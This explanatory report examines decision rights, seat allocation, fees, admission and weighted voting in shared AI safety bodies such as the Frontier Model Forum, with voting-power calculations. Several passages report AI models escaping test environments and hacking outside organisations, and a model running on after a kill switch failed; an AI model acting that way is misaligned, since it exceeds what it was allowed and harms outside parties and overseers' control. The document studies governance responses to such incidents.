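# Decision rights and voting structures in shared AI safety governance bodies

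## What a shared safety body decides, and what it means to hold a vote in it

A shared safety body is an organisation in which several AI developers make decisions about safety together. Most of its members are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Its voting structure is the set of rules for who takes part in a decision, how much weight each participant has, and what a proposal needs to pass. Such bodies are new, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, dates only from 2023. A more ambitious one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still a plan in September 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

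Suppose seven developers share a safety body, and one of them is a week from releasing a new model. Testers at a rival firm, who have early access, find that the model breaks out of its test environment and attacks computers outside it. The developer blames a badly configured test, and someone must decide whether to act.

The case is invented, but it draws on events from 2026. In August Meta blamed a misconfigured test after its Muse model hacked another company, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers; KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both incidents. In the same month Elon Musk, the head of xAI, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI made its decision alone. When a rival holds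 the evidence and a shared body makes the decision, the members must settle questions that a single firm can handle informally: who may put the matter on the agenda, whether the developer votes on its own model, and what happens if the members still disagree on release day.

### Why rivals would share the decision

A developer that holds a model back bears the competitive disadvantage itself. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also warned investors in its stock-market listing prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line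 quoted in Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Both descriptions of the disadvantage come from Anthropic itself. Investors showed no obvious alarm. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

The damage from an accident spreads beyond the developer responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face during a test that had given them no such target. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations. Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Political reactions also spread across developers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, fear of cyberattacks led the US administration to restrict or delay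 access to new models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

In an example with invented numbers, four developers each decide whether to delay a release. Delaying costs a firm 3 units of profit and lowers the expected accident losses of all four firms by 1 unit each. A firm that delays alone loses 3 units and gains 1, for a net loss of 2. If all four delay, each loses 3 and gains 4, and ends up 1 unit better off. But a firm that releases on time while the other three delay ends up 3 units better off. Each firm does better by not delaying, whatever the others do, so nobody delays. An agreement that covers all four fixes this. Delaying together would probably cost each firm less than 3 units, because part of that loss comes from rivals getting ahead, and that part shrinks when the rivals delay too.

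People inside the industry describe their position in much the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading firms could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition makes their proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation.

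Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagrees, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes Meta's position as one in which each company takes responsibility for its own products. The argument has some merit. Amodei (2026) himself describes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, how job candidates who prefer a careful employer push other firms to copy its practices. But such incentives work best when the harm also affects the firm that caused it, through its staff, its customers or the courts. They are weaker when the loss falls on a stranger or on the whole industry. Critics also worry that the largest companies would write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. That concern is more a reason to examine who holds the votes than an argument against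 sharing decisions.

### From sharing information to expelling a member

A shared body's decisions differ in how much control they take from its members. Sharing information takes the least, because members agree only on what they will report to one another, such as a new way of getting round a model's safeguards, and how soon. A vote to fund research spends members' money but doesn't restrict their models. Adopting a standard goes further, because it defines how a careful developer tests or secures a model, and a member that falls short can then be asked to explain why. The Frontier Model Forum works at this less restrictive end of the range. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of safety, and help information flow between industry, government, academia and civil society, and none of them extends to ruling on a particular model.

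A shared body that accredits auditors decides who may check a developer's work. A developer that must choose from an approved list has less freedom to pick a lenient auditor. The planners of the Standards Authority want it to certify independent auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. By contrast, the six technology companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but no shared body draws up a list of approved auditors for them.

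Judging a model is different because the decision singles out one member. The others are voting on a competitor's product, and all of them, including the member being judged, have money at stake. A judgement may also have no consequences, in which case the body has only shared information. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that the large developers already submit their models to outside testing, but he doubts that the tests have any real force.

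In his September plan, Amodei calls on developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, though he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", committing to shut down systems that go wrong and to work out collective responses to new threats. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

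Expulsion comes last on the scale, but its effect depends on what a firm loses with its membership. A firm expelled from a voluntary club loses some information and some reputation, but can still release its model right away. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body whose voluntary reviews could later become conditions for entering the market, in which case expulsion could put a firm out of business.

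### The right to propose, approve, block or carry out

A decision right is recognised authority to propose, approve, block or carry out a given kind of decision. Different parties can hold these rights over the same decision. In the invented case, the rival's testers might have no right to propose anything, so a board member would have to make a proposal based on their findings. The board might have authority to approve a request to hold the model back, and a government agency or the developer might have authority to block it. Only the developer can carry out the request, because its engineers control the model.

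Anthropic held all of these rights itself when it delayed its training run. The Tech Trenches blogger complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei's plan would address part of this complaint by embedding outside experts with employee-like access to a developer, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. Their findings could prompt a decision, but the role as Amodei describes it does not include approving or blocking a release.

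The heads of the leading developers agree on outside testing but disagree about the power to block a release. Axios reported that Amodei wants a federal agency that has this power from its first day, while Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight that starts with voluntary reviews. The difference matters for votes among competitors because the agency Amodei wants could stop a model regardless of how the developers had voted.

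The right to block is narrower than the right to approve because its holder can only keep things as they are. But keeping things as they are may be all that a developer about to release a model wants.

### Members, board and staff

Different levels of the same organisation also make different decisions. The full membership commonly votes on a few large matters, such as changes to the body's constitution. A smaller governing board makes the main decisions between those votes. Staff do the daily work, including choosing which incident reports to pass on and writing the summaries that board members read before they vote. At the Frontier Model Forum, an executive director leads the organisation, and an operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees it. In a larger body, a company might truthfully claim to have a vote but have no say over any particular model, because it can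 vote only at the annual meeting of members.

A shared safety body that wants a say in emergencies has to let its staff act first and give its board the right to confirm or reverse the step afterwards. Otherwise the decision stays with the developer. Fladgate reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Few boards could meet, read the evidence and vote in that time.

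The governing board of a shared body also differs from the board of a member company. Under the White House accord, each signatory aims to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027, and rival companies have no vote in that committee.

### The terms of a single vote

Of the seven developers, the two that founded the body have two votes each and the other five have one each, for a total of nine. They are considering a proposal to ask the developer to hold back its model for thirty days.

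| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting weight | The number or share of votes a member holds | A founder has 2 of the 9 votes, or 22% |
| Threshold | The share of votes a proposal needs to pass | At two-thirds, the proposal needs 6 votes; with 5 it fails |
| Quorum | The share of voters who must take part for a vote to count | The rules require five of the seven members. Four join an emergency call and all say yes, but the vote does not count |
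| Veto | The ability of one member to stop a decision alone | The rules require the developer's consent. The other six members say yes, the developer says no, and the proposal fails |
| Blocking minority | A group too small to pass a proposal but large enough to stop it | The two founders hold 4 votes between them; without them the proposal can reach only 5 |
| Default outcome | What happens if no proposal passes | Five votes favour holding the model back and four oppose it. If a pause needs six votes, the model goes out. If a release needs six votes, it stays in |

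Small differences in how a threshold is worded can change the result of a vote. Suppose one founder and one ordinary member miss a meeting. The five members who attend meet the quorum and hold six votes. If the threshold is two-thirds of all votes, all five must agree. If it is two-thirds of the votes cast, four votes are enough.

A quorum can also give influence to members who stay away. Three ordinary members who vote against the proposal cannot stop it, because the remaining six votes meet the threshold. If the same three stay away, only four members attend, which is too few for a valid vote. This is one reason voting weight is a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote can change the result.

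A veto can also exist without formal rules. The Tech Trenches blogger recalls an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. Under that condition, any rival could block the slowdown by declining to join, and the blogger predicted that one always would.

A voting structure sets out who founds the body, who pays for a seat and who admits new members. It also sets the weight of each vote, the thresholds, vetoes and default outcomes, any rule that counts groups of voters separately, and any seats for public members, who have no material tie to the industry. Finally, it establishes who casts a firm's vote and whom that person answers to, what the result obliges the firm to do, and who keeps the record and bears liability for a joint decision.

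## Who gets a seat: founders, fee-paying tiers and admission votes

The Frontier Model Forum gives each member firm one board seat. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the board had six members in December 2025, one from each firm. Other AI bodies sell seats at a list price or tie them to sponsorship. These rules determine in advance who can vote on safety questions, such as a proposal to hold back a model.

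### One firm, one director

The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. It says its work benefits the public and that it does not lobby, but its fees and directors come from the member firms.

The forum's website has little on how its directors vote. The best evidence is its Form 990, the tax return that tax-exempt organisations file each year in the United States. In its return for July 2023 to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq, the forum reported that it had one class of voting members and that each member could appoint one director. It also reported that no governance decisions needed the approval of members or anyone else outside the board. A firm's only formal say was therefore through its director, and a firm that lost a board vote could not take the matter to a separate vote of the members.

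The return reports five voting board members, although only the four founding firms had directors on the board that year. The fifth vote probably belonged to the executive director, Chris Meserole. The forum listed him as both a director and an officer, and it counted only four of the five voting members as independent, which fits because a paid employee does not qualify. If this reading is right, the firms did not hold every vote, and a vote of the full board could not tie. The 2025 annual report names only the six company representatives as board members. A board of six can tie, and neither document contains a rule for breaking one.

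Neither document sets out a threshold, a quorum or a rule on recusal, and neither do the forum's web pages on governance and membership. The forum does have a conflict-of-interest policy, which every director agrees in writing each year to follow. Some directors must also disclose financial interests and family relations. The policy would cover a director who had privately invested in an AI start-up, but it does not address the more obvious conflict that every company director works for a firm whose models the forum's standards may affect.

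The forum does not publish a fee per firm, but its accounts suggest about $500,000 a year. Siviq records $2,000,000 in membership dues for the year to June 2024, when the forum had four members for most of the year. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $3,000,000 for the next financial year, when it had six. Both figures come to $500,000 per firm, and the forum was also waiting for payments of $500,000 at the end of June 2024. A flat fee of that size would explain all three numbers, though an unequal split could produce the same totals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires a firm to commit to supporting the forum's safety work financially for at least three years, which would come to about $1.5 million on this estimate.

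Giving money to the Frontier Model Forum's projects does not by itself give a donor a vote. Philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of about $12 million. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the forum then took over. In November 2025 the forum awarded more than $5.2 million from the fund to 11 recipients. The forum's six directors all represent AI developers, and none represents the philanthropic donors.

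### Who qualifies as a frontier developer

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. An applicant in November 2026 would need a model better than any in wide use since November 2025 or earlier, so it could trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. If US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, most serious American competitors should qualify.

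The safety criteria leave more room for judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an applicant must have publicly acknowledged that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. Anyone can check these. The applicant must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", and that it supports independent research. Somebody has to decide how much evidence of this is enough, including whether a review process that has never delayed a release counts.

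It is unclear who decides whether to admit a new firm. The forum wrote in its tax return that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members", which could mean that existing firms vote on new ones. But the forum was answering a question about choosing directors, so the phrase may refer only to board seats. Musk's company xAI was not among the six firms represented in December 2025, but that alone does not show it was rejected, since it may never have applied.

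Organisations that do not build frontier models cannot meet the capability test, but the founders originally planned an advisory role for them. In its founding statement of 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an advisory board within months, with members from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In 2024 it still described a global advisory board, which would include academia and civil society, as a future plan. By September 2026 its account of its governance mentioned only the executive director and the operating board. An advisory board would have given critics a recognised place to object, though without a vote.

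### Seats at a list price

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes the price of a seat, which the Frontier Model Forum does not. It supports open-source software for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported that the foundation began in December 2025 as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to connect to tools and data, which Anthropic donated.

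A Platinum member pays $350,000 and gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. There are only eight such seats, and the Platinum members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). The foundation now lists the tier as unavailable, so newcomers cannot buy a seat, and in practice the seats work much like seats reserved for founders.

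Gold members pay $200,000 each and share one board seat, for which they may nominate candidates and vote. Eleven organisations joined at this level in the two quarters that the foundation reported on in May and October 2026. At list prices, these eleven together pay at least $2.2 million, more than six times the Platinum fee. A Gold member that loses the election has paid over half the Platinum fee without getting its own representative on the board.

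Silver fees depend on headcount. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation and $10,000 otherwise. For a company with 5,000 or more, the corresponding fees are $75,000 and $95,000. The foundation counts the employees of the ultimate parent company, so a large group cannot get a lower fee by joining through a small subsidiary. Silver members can join working groups and nominate people for committees, but the published benefits do not include a board seat.

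Platinum members have influence beyond their eight board votes. The Agentic AI Foundation says they are eligible for every standing committee, can nominate people for officer positions and have a say in which new projects it approves. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists a chair from Amazon Web Services and a treasurer from Google. A Gold or Silver company that wants the foundation to adopt its software therefore depends partly on people who work for Platinum members, some of which may sell a competing product.

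The fee page doesn't give a threshold for board votes and refers to the foundation's charter for the governing rules. Its wording has also changed. In April 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* promised Platinum members "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". By October it was offering them "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy. This may only be a change in marketing, since both versions guaranteed a board seat.

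A limit of one seat per member works only if the rules also define a member. *Governing Board*, from LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation organisation, lists eight people, five of whom come from two corporate groups. One works for IBM and two for Red Hat, which IBM owns. Another works for Huawei, and the general members' representative works for Futurewei, Huawei's research company in the United States. Some may be on the board because they chair a committee, and the list does not show which of them can vote. But a safety body that gave separate seats to a parent company and its subsidiary would double that group's votes while appearing to treat every member equally.

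### Sponsors, projects and mixed boards

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, defines a member as an organisation that has committed to be an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of its programme. The alliance consists of two legal entities, a charity for research and a trade association for industry work such as lobbying. Each has a governing board that handles money and legal matters. A steering committee advises on strategy, and project leaders make the daily decisions. The alliance's governance summary does not give a price for membership, a method for choosing directors or a threshold for their votes.

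| | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Developers or large-scale deployers of frontier models that meet the safety criteria | Companies at any paid tier; approved non-profits, universities and government bodies as Associates | Organisations that commit to being anchor sponsors |
| Cost of a seat | Not published; about $500,000 a year on the estimate above | $350,000 for a guaranteed seat, with none available; $200,000 to compete for a shared one | Not given in the governance summary |
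| Who sits by right | One director per member firm | The eight Platinum members | Not given |
| Who is elected | Nobody; firms appoint their directors | The holder of the shared Gold seat | Not given |
| Published voting rule | One class of voting members; no threshold | Board seats by tier; fee page refers to the charter | Boards or their delegates approve certain projects; no threshold |
| Votes for non-companies | None of the six directors comes from one | None for Associates; a non-company can buy a higher tier | Not given |
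| Main work | Safety practices, research and information sharing | Open-source software and standards for agents | Open-source AI projects |

Three older or more specialised bodies fall between a developers' club and a software foundation. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to produce guidance on responsible AI. In early 2017 it added directors from outside the founding companies, including one from the American Civil Liberties Union. MLCommons, a consortium launched in 2020, is best known for measuring how fast hardware runs AI models. Its founding board had directors from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and a Harvard professor. The Coalition for Secure AI began in 2024 under OASIS, a standards organisation, with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its top-level founding sponsors.

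Of all these bodies, the Frontier Model Forum comes closest to deciding safety questions for frontier developers as a group. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Two months later, the Forum published a brief describing an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It has also proposed reporting tiers that sort biological safety test results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. A seat on such a body gives a firm influence over what its critics get to see, but losing a vote there does not stop any firm from releasing a model.

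The Agentic AI Foundation and the AI Alliance mainly run technical projects, though some of their choices affect safety. For example, a protocol that connects agents to tools can make it easier or harder to limit what an agent does. The AI Alliance uses standard open licences for the projects it manages, and its boards or their delegates must approve exceptions, for instance if there are concerns about safe use. It also bars confidential information from all its projects, discussions and events. This suits open software but makes the alliance a poor place for a developer to report an unpatched way around its model's safeguards.

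MLCommons influences safety through measurement. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how models respond to hazardous prompts. Whoever votes on such a test helps decide which failures affect a developer's score. The Coalition for Secure AI focuses on protecting AI systems from attack, and the Partnership on AI issues voluntary guidance. None of these three organizations has the power to approve a frontier model.

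### What each kind of seat does to outsiders

Giving each member one seat benefits small firms once they are admitted. If the Frontier Model Forum admitted a developer with 200 employees, its director would have one vote, the same as Google's. Getting admitted would be harder, because the developer would need a frontier model and, on the estimate above, $500,000 a year. That sum is trivial for Google but equals a few engineers' salaries at a start-up. A firm that makes safety tools but has no model of its own would not qualify even if it could pay the fee.

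Fee tiers let small firms join cheaply but keep most of them off the board. The same toolmaker, with 60 employees, could join the Agentic AI Foundation for $10,000, attend meetings, join working groups and propose new ones. But if it objected to a decision of the governing board, it would have to persuade a larger member to speak for it. The foundation's membership is broad, but most members are in tiers without a guaranteed vote.

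Seats reserved for founders favour the firms that mattered when the body began. If a new developer overtook every rival in 2027, it would have to wait for one of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members to leave, or win the election for the shared seat, to get a vote there. Meanwhile, Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, would keep its vote. The newcomer would have a better chance at the Frontier Model Forum, which has no comparable published cap. It might still struggle to show a safety record, because a young company has had few opportunities to build one.

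Founders have a fair claim to guaranteed seats at the start, as compensation for the risk of paying the first bills and agreeing to share information before any sign that others will follow. These seats also keep members who joined late and contributed little from taking control of a new body. The claim weakens as the body grows, because the founders have by then benefited from their early investment. Giving founders' seats a fixed term would preserve most of the incentive while allowing the board's membership to change.

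Critics do worst under fee tiers, even though they appear to be welcome. In May 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, had joined as an Associate member, as had the US Army, Sandia National Laboratories and several universities. Associates pay nothing and have no vote. In the same announcement, the foundation welcomed TRON, a blockchain network, as a Gold member. Unlike Consumer Reports, TRON may nominate a candidate for the board.

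Whether a member can take part in the election depends on how much it paid. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported in October that the Gates Foundation had joined at the Gold level, so a non-profit with enough money can take part. Consumer groups and university researchers rarely have $200,000 to join at that level. A fee waiver gets them into working groups, but only a reserved seat would give them a vote. Bodies with public members have tried reserving seats.

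The Partnership on AI put non-company directors on its board, but Access Now, a digital rights group, still resigned from the partnership in October 2020, writing that it had not found that the organisation changed its member companies' attitudes. Firms can ignore a body's conclusions even when outsiders have seats on it, especially when the body issues only advice.

The way a body allocates seats also affects how willing its members are to admit others. When the Frontier Model Forum went from four firms to six, each founder's share of the company votes fell from 25% to about 17%. A seventh firm would reduce it to about 14%. At the Agentic AI Foundation, new members below Platinum bring in fees without reducing the eight guaranteed seats. The foundation signed up 97 companies as Gold or Silver members in its first three months and had 305 members in total by October 2026. The forum had added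 two firms by December 2025. Much of the gap comes from their different purposes, since far more companies use AI agents than train frontier models. But even if the forum had many eligible applicants, its members would have a reason to hesitate that the foundation's largest members don't, because each new firm would dilute their votes.

### Admission as a vote among competitors

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism is a precedent from outside AI. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their platforms. Among other things, its members share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images and videos. When one company adds a propaganda video's hash to the shared database, the others can find copies without discovering the video themselves. A platform outside the forum lacks this help, and the members lose whatever it might have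 contributed.

Founding companies held seats on the forum's board, which could give them a conflict of interest when a rival applied to join. WIRED reported in 2024 on how the forum handled an application from TikTok, which competes with Facebook and YouTube for viewers and advertisers. Directors from those companies could not assess the application without also affecting a competitor of their employers.

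Suppose four founders vote on a competitor's application. If admission must be unanimous, any one founder can block it. If it requires three votes, two founders can block it by opposing it or abstaining. If it requires two, blocking it takes three founders. The founders set the threshold before the applicant exists or has any say in it, and an applicant has no vote to change it.

Inaction further strengthens the founders' position. It usually helps a developer with a model to release, but an applicant stays outside until somebody approves it. A founder that prefers not to oppose a rival openly can ask for more documents or postpone the application to the next meeting, and there may never be a recorded vote against the applicant.

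A safety body can also have good reasons to refuse an applicant. Its members share sensitive information, and a new member might leak it, use it to attack the others or hand it to a government they distrust. At the Frontier Model Forum, this information includes ways to defeat a model's safeguards. A director who wants to weaken a competitor might raise the same objection as one who worries about a leak, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which motive was behind it.

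Published criteria help because a rejected applicant can point to the ones it has met. They help most when anyone can verify them, as with the Frontier Model Forum's requirement for published risk guidelines, and least when they require sufficient evidence of a good record. Requiring written reasons and a decision by a set deadline would make it harder to delay an application quietly. A body could also have an independent reviewer decide whether an applicant meets the criteria, and let members vote only on specific security objections.

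A governance body could also give developers access to warnings without giving them a vote. A developer that the members did not trust with a board seat might still receive reports of dangerous flaws in its own models, or of attacks under way against the whole industry. The members would keep control of the board, and a dispute over admission would not leave the excluded firm's users unprotected. The firm would still have reason to want a seat, because without one it would have no say in standards that it might later have to meet.

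## How votes are weighted, and why weight differs from power

The body must decide how much each member firm's vote counts. Members may all have the same number of votes, or their votes may increase with how much they pay in or how much they use a shared system. Some organisations count each ballot twice, once by member and once by contribution, and pass a proposal only if it wins both counts. When the weights differ, a firm with 20% of the votes can have exactly as much power to affect the outcome as one with 25%, and a firm with 6% can have none.

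### What a vote could stand for

With equal votes, members don't have to argue about how to measure each member's weight. Equal votes also suit the evidence a safety body handles, because a test result showing that a model attacks other computers matters just as much whether Google or a start-up of 200 people found it. And they make it harder for the largest developers to write rules that only they can afford to meet.

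The objection comes from those large developers. Suppose seven members vote on a limit for training runs above a certain size, and only two of them train models that large. The other five can pass the limit without restricting their own training, and they gain if it slows their strongest competitors. The two might then leave, and the body would be of little use without the largest developers.

Weighted voting gives each member votes in proportion to some quantity. Fees are the easiest quantity to check, because the body collects them itself. But members could then buy influence cheaply. A large developer could easily afford ten times the estimated fee for a Frontier Model Forum seat.

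Compute, the processing power a firm uses to train and run its models, tracks risk more closely because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. But developers guard these figures, and members would have to agree on whether rented capacity counts toward the developer's votes or those of the cloud company that owns the chips. Weighting votes by compute would also reward firms for building faster, since it would give them more say over limits on the pace of development.

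If votes were weighted by revenue, listed companies' figures could be checked against their audited accounts. But Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from products other than AI, so their votes would depend on which sales they chose to count as AI. A developer that delayed a release for safety reasons would also lose votes along with sales. Weighting votes by number of users would reflect how many people a bad release could reach. However, it's unclear whether someone who uses a model through a search engine counts as a user, and a developer that publishes its model for download can't know how many people run it.

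All four measures tend to give the most votes to the firms whose models most need checking. Weighting by contribution makes sense in a lending fund, where members vote on what happens to their own money. A safety decision also puts people outside the body at risk, and they have no votes. The better argument for weighting is that large developers can leave, and extra votes may persuade them to stay.

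### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose proposed a way to measure voting power in 1946. Few people noticed, and several scholars later reinvented the method without knowing of his work, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) recount in *A Priori Voting Power*. The most common version is now named after one of these scholars, the American jurist John Banzhaf.

The Banzhaf index is calculated from every possible coalition, meaning any set of members that vote yes, whether or not they have agreed to act together. A member is decisive in a coalition if the proposal passes with its vote and fails without it. A member's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

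Suppose five firms, A to E, have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible coalitions of yes voters, counting the empty one. If a proposal needs 51 votes, 15 of the 32 coalitions can pass it. The table sorts those 15 by which firms could defeat the proposal by leaving the coalition.

| Firms that are decisive | Passing coalitions |
|---|---|
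| A alone | ABC, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE |
| A and B | AB, ABD, ABE |
| A and C | AC, ACD, ACE |
| A, D and E | ADE |
| B, C and D | BCD, BCDE |
| None | ABCD, ABCDE |

A is decisive 11 times, B and C 5 times each, D 3 times and E once, for a total of 25. A therefore has 11/25, or 44%, of the power. B and C have 20% each, even though B has five more votes, because given the same votes from the other firms, C can pass a proposal whenever B can. E is decisive only when A and D vote yes and B and C vote no, since A and D together are one vote short.

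Raising the threshold to 75 cuts the number of passing coalitions from 15 to 7. Firm A belongs to all 7 and now has a veto, because the other four firms have only 60 votes between them.

| Firm | Votes | Decisive at 51 | Banzhaf index at 51 | Decisive at 75 | Banzhaf index at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 11 | 44% | 7 | 37% |
| B | 25 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 26% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 20% | 3 | 16% |
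| D | 10 | 3 | 12% | 3 | 16% |
| E | 5 | 1 | 4% | 1 | 5% |

A's Banzhaf index falls from 44% to 37% when the threshold rises from 51 to 75, even though A gains a veto. Felsenthal and Machover warn against this comparison because the index measures each member's share of the total power under one rule. It can be used to compare A with B at a threshold of 51, but it is unreliable for comparing A at 51 with A at 75. For that they recommend Penrose's original measure, the probability that a member is decisive when all the others vote at random. The other four firms can vote in 16 ways, and A is decisive in 11 of them at a threshold of 51 and in 7 at 75. B is decisive in 5 of the 16 ways the others can vote at both thresholds, although its Banzhaf index rises from 20% to 26%.

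A's vote changes the result less often at 75 because most proposals fail whatever A does, but A is better able to block proposals. The sociologist James Coleman separated the power to prevent action from the power to start it, and both can be calculated from the same counts. At 51, A can stop 11 of the 15 coalitions that would otherwise pass, and at 75 it can stop all seven. But A's support turns 11 of the 17 failing coalitions into winning ones at 51, and only 7 of 25 at 75. If the body must vote to hold a model back, a developer worried about its own release would prefer the higher threshold, while one worried about a rival's release might not.

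Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954, derived from the theory of games in which players bargain over a prize. In their model, the five firms join the yes side one at a time. The pivotal firm is the one whose arrival brings the total up to the threshold, and a firm's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of the 120 possible orders in which it is pivotal. At a threshold of 51, the indices are 45, 20, 20, 12 and 3%, almost the same as the Banzhaf figures. At 75 they are 47, 22, 13, 13 and 5%, so A's index rises slightly instead of falling. A's veto makes it pivotal whenever it joins last, which happens in a fifth of the orders.

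The Shapley-Shubik index estimates the share of a prize each voter could expect to win, so it fits a vote on dividing a research budget. Penrose's approach seems to be a better fit for a vote on whether a model is safe enough, since there may be nothing to divide.

### When firms don't vote independently

The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if every firm voted by tossing a coin. Felsenthal and Machover accept that no real firm votes this way, and call what they measure a priori power, the influence that the rules alone give a member. Actual power also depends on which members agree with each other.

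Investments between AI developers are a reason to doubt that their votes are independent. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. An investor doesn't necessarily control how the firm votes, but it has a stake in the firm's success, and the firm may rely on it for chips and data centres.

Suppose firm A in the example buys a large stake in D, and D then always votes with A. Together they have 50 votes, and the other three firms also have 50. At a threshold of 51, nothing can pass without the pair, so A and D have a veto that the written rules don't grant. They need only one partner to pass a measure. The pair's Banzhaf index is 70%, and B, C and E have 10% each. B and C have the same number of votes as before, but their index has halved. E's index has risen because its 5 votes are now as useful to the pair as B's 25.

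Shared interests can have the opposite effect. If all five firms dislike a proposal to publish every failed safety test, they will all vote no, and none of them will be decisive. Voting records would show how often this happens, but AI bodies do not publish any. Until they do, an index is most useful for checking a rule before anyone adopts it, including what happens if the pairs of members most likely to vote together do so.

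### The Council that gave Luxembourg a vote

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a voting rule that would have failed such a check. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg's single vote could change the result only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. So Luxembourg had no power, even though it held about 6% of the votes. Belgium, with twice as many votes, was decisive in 6 of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote, and France in 10 of 32.

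Luxembourg's vote could still affect the outcome of some decisions. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted decisions also needed the approval of four of the six states. France, Germany and Italy could reach 12 votes by themselves, but they needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg.

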